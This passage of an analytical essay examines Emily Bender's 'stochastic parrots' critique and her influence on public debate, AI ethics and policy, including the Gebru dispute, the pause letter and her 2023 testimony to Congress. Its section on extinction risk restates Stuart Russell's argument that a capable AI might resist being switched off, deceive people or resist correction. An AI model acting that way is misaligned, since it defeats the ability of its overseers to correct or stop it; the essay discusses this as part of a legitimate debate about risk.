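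Bender has since turned the second response into rules for writers. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises writers to describe software by its function, to give agency to the people who build and use it, and to avoid metaphors of thinking. Bender and her co-author, Nanna Inie, have worked together on sorting anthropomorphizing language into categories. For words about thinking, they suggest "image labeling" in place of "image recognition", and "probabilistic automation" in place of "artificial intelligence". For communication, they suggest saying that people "input" text and the software "outputs" it, rather than that people ask a chatbot something. For agency, "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". Emotional words are harder to spot, but saying that a model "struggles" with a task, or that a user had to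 "coax" it, implies that it has feelings. The remaining categories are job titles such as "tutor", and human names and pronouns.

An invented news sentence might read, "The airline has hired an AI agent that understands what passengers want and decides who deserves a refund." Under these rules, it might become, "The airline uses software built on a language model to sort passengers' messages and issue refunds under limits that its managers set." The reporter can't write the second version without finding out whether the managers set limits. If they didn't, and no employee reviews the refunds, that is probably the story. I think the best argument for the rules is that following them makes reporters go back to the company with questions.

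Some of the substitutions are worse than the words they replace. Bender and Inie would change "hallucination" to "undesirable output", which could also mean an insult or a badly formatted table. "False statement" would be clearer. For "AI agent" they offer "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", chosen partly for its ugly acronym. This joking phrase passes judgment on the software, and it is inaccurate when someone does verify the results. Assigning all agency to people can also mislead if the software took a series of steps that nobody specified or looked at.

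The common justification for such rules is that human-sounding descriptions make people trust machines too much. Inie, Bender and two colleagues tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, a paper for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They surveyed 954 people about fictitious AI products, randomly showing them either anthropomorphizing descriptions or versions rewritten to avoid such language, and asked which of two products they would trust. Overall, participants trusted products with anthropomorphizing descriptions no more than those with plain ones. The combination of product type and kind of anthropomorphizing seemed to matter more than the wording alone. Age was the only demographic factor associated with a preference for either style.

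The experiment does not support the claim that this wording raises trust in general. It measured what people said about short descriptions of products they had never used. Years of headlines about machines that think could still have an effect that such a survey would miss. The case for the rules therefore has to rest on accuracy and on making clear who is responsible, which the experiment did not test.

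### The podcast and the book

Since 2022 Bender has also hosted the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They choose a piece of AI hype and criticise it line by line. Their third episode, recorded in September 2022, was one of three on a long blog post by a Google vice president. In the podcast's introduction, Hanna says the hosts "seek catharsis in this age of AI hype", and Bender adds that they have learned always to read the footnotes. Catharsis appeals to people who are already fed up, so the podcast probably does more to equip existing sceptics than to persuade new ones. It follows the news closely. The notes to the 16 November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), welcome American voters' rejection of data centres and accuse leading Democrats of moving closer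 to the technology industry and to "AI safety" campaigners.

In their book *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, Bender and Hanna argue that artificial intelligence is "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They write that AI won't replace people's work but will make it much worse. On 19 May, the Guardian ran a review by Steven Poole under a headline about "debunking myths of the AI revolution", and New Scientist ran one by Alex Wilkins under a headline that called the book "a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble". The book isn't even-handed, as its title shows, but it can still be right about particular myths. LiveScience, Literary Hub, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and other outlets ran excerpts, so people could read the argument without buying the book.

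### Did the parrot mislead people?

In 2025 Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, complained on X that the political left had "completely abdicated" its part in discussing humanity's long-term future. Achiam did not blame Bender, but Dan Kagan-Kans did in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), an article for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The article describes the "autocomplete view" that LLMs only produce likely strings of words, and calls Bender the person "probably most responsible" for it. Kagan-Kans quotes versions of this view from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and from the novelist Cory Doctorow, who called AI "just a word guessing program" in a speech at Bender's university.

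Kagan-Kans compares this to dismissing carbon dioxide's effect on the climate because the gas makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. That amount sounds negligible until one learns how the gas absorbs heat, just as predicting the next word sounds trivial until one asks what a system has to learn to do it well. He also notes, much as Michael had, that no improvement in the models could refute Bender's thesis. Bender knows this, but most people who repeat the slogan third-hand don't, and they think they are talking about what the software can do.

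That last point is right, and it is the most serious objection to using the parrot metaphor to educate the public. A reader who took the metaphor as a forecast would have expected the models to stop improving. In autumn 2025, n+1 predicted that they would, weeks before three companies released markedly stronger ones.

The claim about Bender's responsibility is harder to establish, partly because four magazine quotations are too few to show what the left in general thought. Some of the writers clearly knew her work, since Bender's list of appearances includes James Gleick's "The Parrot in the Machine" in The New York Review of Books and a 2025 article in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, whom Kagan-Kans also quotes. But people on the left had other reasons to doubt the industry. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that technology companies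 had lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrency. Kagan-Kans also largely exempts ordinary reporters. He finds The New Yorker, New York and The New York Times much more willing to consider a range of views, though all three had quoted or profiled Bender.

Bender says people have stretched the phrase "stochastic parrots". She told IEEE Spectrum in June 2026 that it referred only to LLMs that generate text, not to all AI, and that she had not meant it as an insult, according to *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, a summary of the interview by the news site AInauten. The 2021 paper supports her account of the phrase's scope. But her answer does not address Kagan-Kans's complaint, which is about whether the phrase gives the public a useful idea of what LLMs can do.

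Even some sympathetic writers now want a different metaphor. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who teaches a course on critical approaches to AI, calls the "stochastic parrot" analogy "increasingly contested" and went back to the 2021 text to work out what it meant. In *on flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he prefers the term "stochastic flocks" for systems made of several AI agents. The new term keeps the idea of randomness and adds that the agents interact.

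Bender does not fit Kagan-Kans's further argument that people who think AI is fake will see no need to regulate it. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, she told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that regulators should attend to present harms to workers, the environment, education and healthcare. *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports her concern that the new money could buy influence over officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers. She wanted policymakers to hear from people who live near data centres, and from workers who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job".

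## Use by policymakers and the AI ethics community

### The dispute at Google

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and pollution. Google's attempt to keep its employees' names off the stochastic parrots paper made it famous, but many in this community would have read it anyway because it covered several of these harms together.

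Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a well-known study showing that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. Google called it a resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said she had told the company she would leave unless it met certain conditions. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. The paper may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2020) reported Gebru's account that she lost her job after writing to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing Google of paying lip service to diversity. Her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

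Dean also told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He complained that it ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given Google's reviewers only a day. Bender passed a draft to a reporter, whose article, MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), lets readers partly check Dean's complaint. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the kind of work Dean meant, but argued that it was not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, the conference's reviewers could have asked the authors to fill them.

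Four of the six authors worked at Google, and Bender asked the magazine not to name them. She could speak because she had tenure, and she said the affair showed the value of academic freedom. She feared a "chilling effect" because many leading experts on AI ethics worked for the companies they studied. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". The Next Web collected reactions from researchers who thought this was a strange way to describe a firing.

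*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, a 2024 paper on who gets taken seriously in AI ethics work, treats such cases as reference points for people who do ethics inside technology companies. It also notes that Google published a blog post promoting an earlier article by Mitchell and Gebru on model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works, but published no similar post about the parrots paper. The dispute makes the parrots paper's influence harder to interpret, because someone who cites it may accept Bender's theory of meaning, care about energy use or biased data, or only want an example of a company interfering with research.

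### DAIR and the "AI pause" letter

Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) lists Bender as a faculty affiliate. On 17 March 2023, the institute held *Stochastic Parrots Day*, where the authors and their guests discussed what had happened since the paper came out. They counted the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content among the harms that had followed.

Eleven days later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support, and Bender and her co-authors objected. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring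 present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

On 31 March the four listed authors replied in a joint statement. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought that fear and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those proposals. They traced the fear to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. They wrote that the letter had left out the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people.

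Bender and her co-authors wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI, but they didn't want to leave those decisions to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

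Press coverage tended to overlook differences among the four authors. Devin Coldewey's TechCrunch article *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* quoted the statement at length but wrongly reported that Google had pushed out all four, when Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington.

Reporters also began to describe a split between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", the field concerned with keeping advanced systems under control. Bender objected in a July 2023 blog post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She argued that a schism divides something that was once whole, and that these groups had never been united. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who wrote about the dispute over the letter, describe the groups as "two overlapping communities".

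Roytburg and Miller have since measured the overlap between the two communities by mapping who writes papers with whom. The blogger bradleclerc reports in *Closing the Gap* that they found 83.1 per cent of collaboration stays within one community, and that removing the top 1 per cent of authors who bridge the two would cut every link between them. These figures support Bender's claim that there are two groups, though a few people evidently belong to both. They don't show whether the groups were ever closer.

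### Is extinction risk a distraction?

Bender calls talk of extinction a "deflection" because it places the danger in the technology rather than in the choices of the people who build and sell it. The criticism is fair when applied to executives who speak of AI as if it were beyond anyone's control, but it doesn't fit the pause letter, which asked companies to make different choices.

She has also described existential risk as the idea that an AI "might become sentient and turn on us". The better arguments for it don't depend on sentience or malice. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no feelings and no wish to live, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. A far more capable system with a badly chosen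 goal would have the same reason to deceive people or resist correction, and might succeed.

The octopus argument is not an answer to this. Even if a language model handles only form, the text it produces will have effects if its owner connects it to an email account and lets it run code. Bender's own examples include software that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, which does harm even though it doesn't understand what a benefit is.

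The charge of longtermism has a similar weakness, because someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years can worry about people alive now without caring about the far future. Longtermism may still explain why some donors pay for this research, and it is reasonable to ask whose interests they serve. The campaign has also widened since 2023. The Center for AI Safety reports that a later letter from the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, drew over 50,000 signatures, including those of religious leaders and public figures from left and right. The letter would keep the ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in", which partly meets the parrots authors' demand that more people have a say.

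In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether discussion of existential risk from AI distracts the public in the United States and Britain from present harms. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern. The results leave open whether such discussion diverts legislators' time and research money, which Bender has more reason to worry about.

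Some critics of AI hype take a different position. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who became known for exposing AI products that don't work, wrote "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. They want institutional reform and a society better able to absorb shocks. They support much of what the AI ethics community asks for but drop the claim that the technology is mostly illusion, so better models don't undermine their position.

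### Contacts with government

Officials, like reporters, mostly came to Bender after ChatGPT was released. Her January 2025 curriculum vitae lists about 25 contacts with governments and international bodies in 2023 and 2024. The only earlier contact it lists with a national politician is a 2018 round table with Senator Maria Cantwell.

| Body | Contacts on Bender's list |
|---|---|
| White House | Science office, March 2023; the president's science adviser, April and July 2023 |
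| Congress | Testimony in October 2023; briefings, round tables and talks with members or staff from May 2023 to February 2024 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Three consultations, October 2023 to April 2024; a talk with Alex Hanna, July 2024 |
| Government Accountability Office | Three-day expert meeting on generative AI, March 2024 |
| National Institute of Justice | Consultation with a research adviser, February 2024 |
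| City of Seattle | Consultation with staff, May 2023; a place on the Generative AI Policy Advisory Group |
| United Nations | Human rights round table, June 2023; panel at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, October 2023 |
| International Monetary Fund | Closed-door round table, November 2023 |

Every member of Congress on the list is a Democrat. Republicans already controlled the House, and in January 2025, the month of the CV, they also took control of the Senate and the White House. Her contacts in the administration and the Senate were therefore about to lose much of their power.

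### The testimony of October 2023

On 18 October 2023, Bender testified before two subcommittees of the House of Representatives' science committee. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in her opening statement that the hearing was about which questions to answer and which tools to build in order to govern AI.

Bender (2023) began *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* by calling "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that "only muddies the waters". She advised policymakers to talk about automation instead, so that they could ask what a company is automating and why, how well it works for that use, who benefits, who gets hurt, and which existing laws apply. Her examples of things sold as AI included systems that help set bail or sort job applications, facial recognition, social media feeds, machine translation and chatbots. She also included platforms such as Uber and Amazon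 Mechanical Turk, where software assigns work to people and lets customers treat those workers almost as components.

Bender explained ChatGPT by comparing it to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives answers such as "Signs point to yes". Players learn to ask it yes-or-no questions because most of its answers suit only those. She argued that ChatGPT users similarly phrase their input so that a likely continuation will read as an answer. She told the members that ChatGPT's "only task" is to produce a likely next word according to its training text. This description was incomplete even in 2023, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers.

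She named seven kinds of harm:

- synthetic media polluting the sources people rely on for information
- bias in search results, advertising, housing, employment and justice
- exploited workers and stolen data
- carbon emissions and water use
- surveillance of citizens, migrants, workers and prisoners
- automated systems that cut social services or replace them with something worse
- skilled jobs turned into insecure gig work

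Bender recommended five remedies. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media or when automated pattern matching has played a part in a decision about them. Companies should disclose what they trained a system on and how well it performs. It should be clear which person or organisation is accountable for any harm from each output. People harmed by an automated system should have recourse. The government should fund research in the humanities and social sciences on how technology affects society.

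For the second remedy, which drew most directly on her own research, she cited her guide to data statements alongside Gebru's datasheets and the model cards of Mitchell and colleagues. None of the five remedies depends on her theory of meaning, so a member of Congress who believed that ChatGPT understood language could still have voted for all of them. This probably made her testimony more useful to legislators than an explanation of form and meaning would have been.

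The House Science Committee (2023) lists three other witnesses. Elham Tabassi came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Caleb Watney runs the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes scientific and technological progress. The witnesses differed most clearly over public money. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) asked how the government could get the most from its spending on AI research and development. Bender asked it to pay scholars of society to study how automation affects people. Kratsios became head of the White House science office in 2025, which gave him far more direct power over federal policy than Bender has had.

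### Looking for effects on policy

Bender lists a meeting or a panel for each of the White House, the Government Accountability Office, the National Institute of Justice, the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, but doesn't say what came of it. A meeting shows that officials wanted to hear from her, but evidence that she influenced them would have to come from a document that cites her, adopts wording she proposed or changed after she commented on a draft.

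Seattle is the most promising case, because a policy advisory group is much closer to the drafting than a single conversation is. But the entry doesn't list which clauses she suggested or whether the city kept them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, has described AI in the same terms as Bender, but that may not reflect her influence. In February 2023 Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the commission, warned companies in a post called "Keep your AI claims in check" that AI is "a marketing term". Bender used the phrase before Congress that October. Her first recorded consultation with the commission was also in October, so those meetings can't have led to the post. Atleson may have read her earlier work, or he may have reached the same view from seeing many advertisements.

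President Biden's executive order on AI, signed twelve days after the hearing, matched Bender's views only in part. It called for guidance on labelling synthetic content, which she had asked for, but the pause letter had included the same request, so the match isn't evidence of her influence in particular. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, a measure aimed at dangers she had just called a distraction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

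### The 2026 bills and the data centre votes

By December 2026 the main proposals in Congress had moved further from Bender's list. "The strongest AI bills yet", an article published that month in Transformer, describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow. These measures make sense only if models are, or soon will be, very capable, an assumption Bender has spent years attacking.

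The SAFE AI Act is close to Bender's position on one point. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Bender told Congress that computer programs can't take responsibility, so a person or organisation must. People who fear autonomous machines can thus support the same clause as people who think the machines have no agency.

Local politics has dealt more directly with the harms she stresses. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure", November 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the energy used in training, and Bender's testimony to Congress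 mentioned carbon and water. This overlap doesn't show that she influenced the votes, because residents experience noise and rising electricity bills directly, and rising bills were not among the harms she listed for Congress. A campaign leaflet that quoted her, or organisers who said they had learned of the problem from her work, would be evidence of influence.

After the elections, Bender and Hanna complained on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that leading Democrats were courting both the technology industry and "AI safety" campaigners. Grouping the two together is hard to reconcile with the bills in Congress that would let the government stop the companies from releasing their models. The hosts also criticised the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on building permits that critics call a giveaway to the data centre industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical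 of the industry, sided with them and had sent Congress a statement on the bill.
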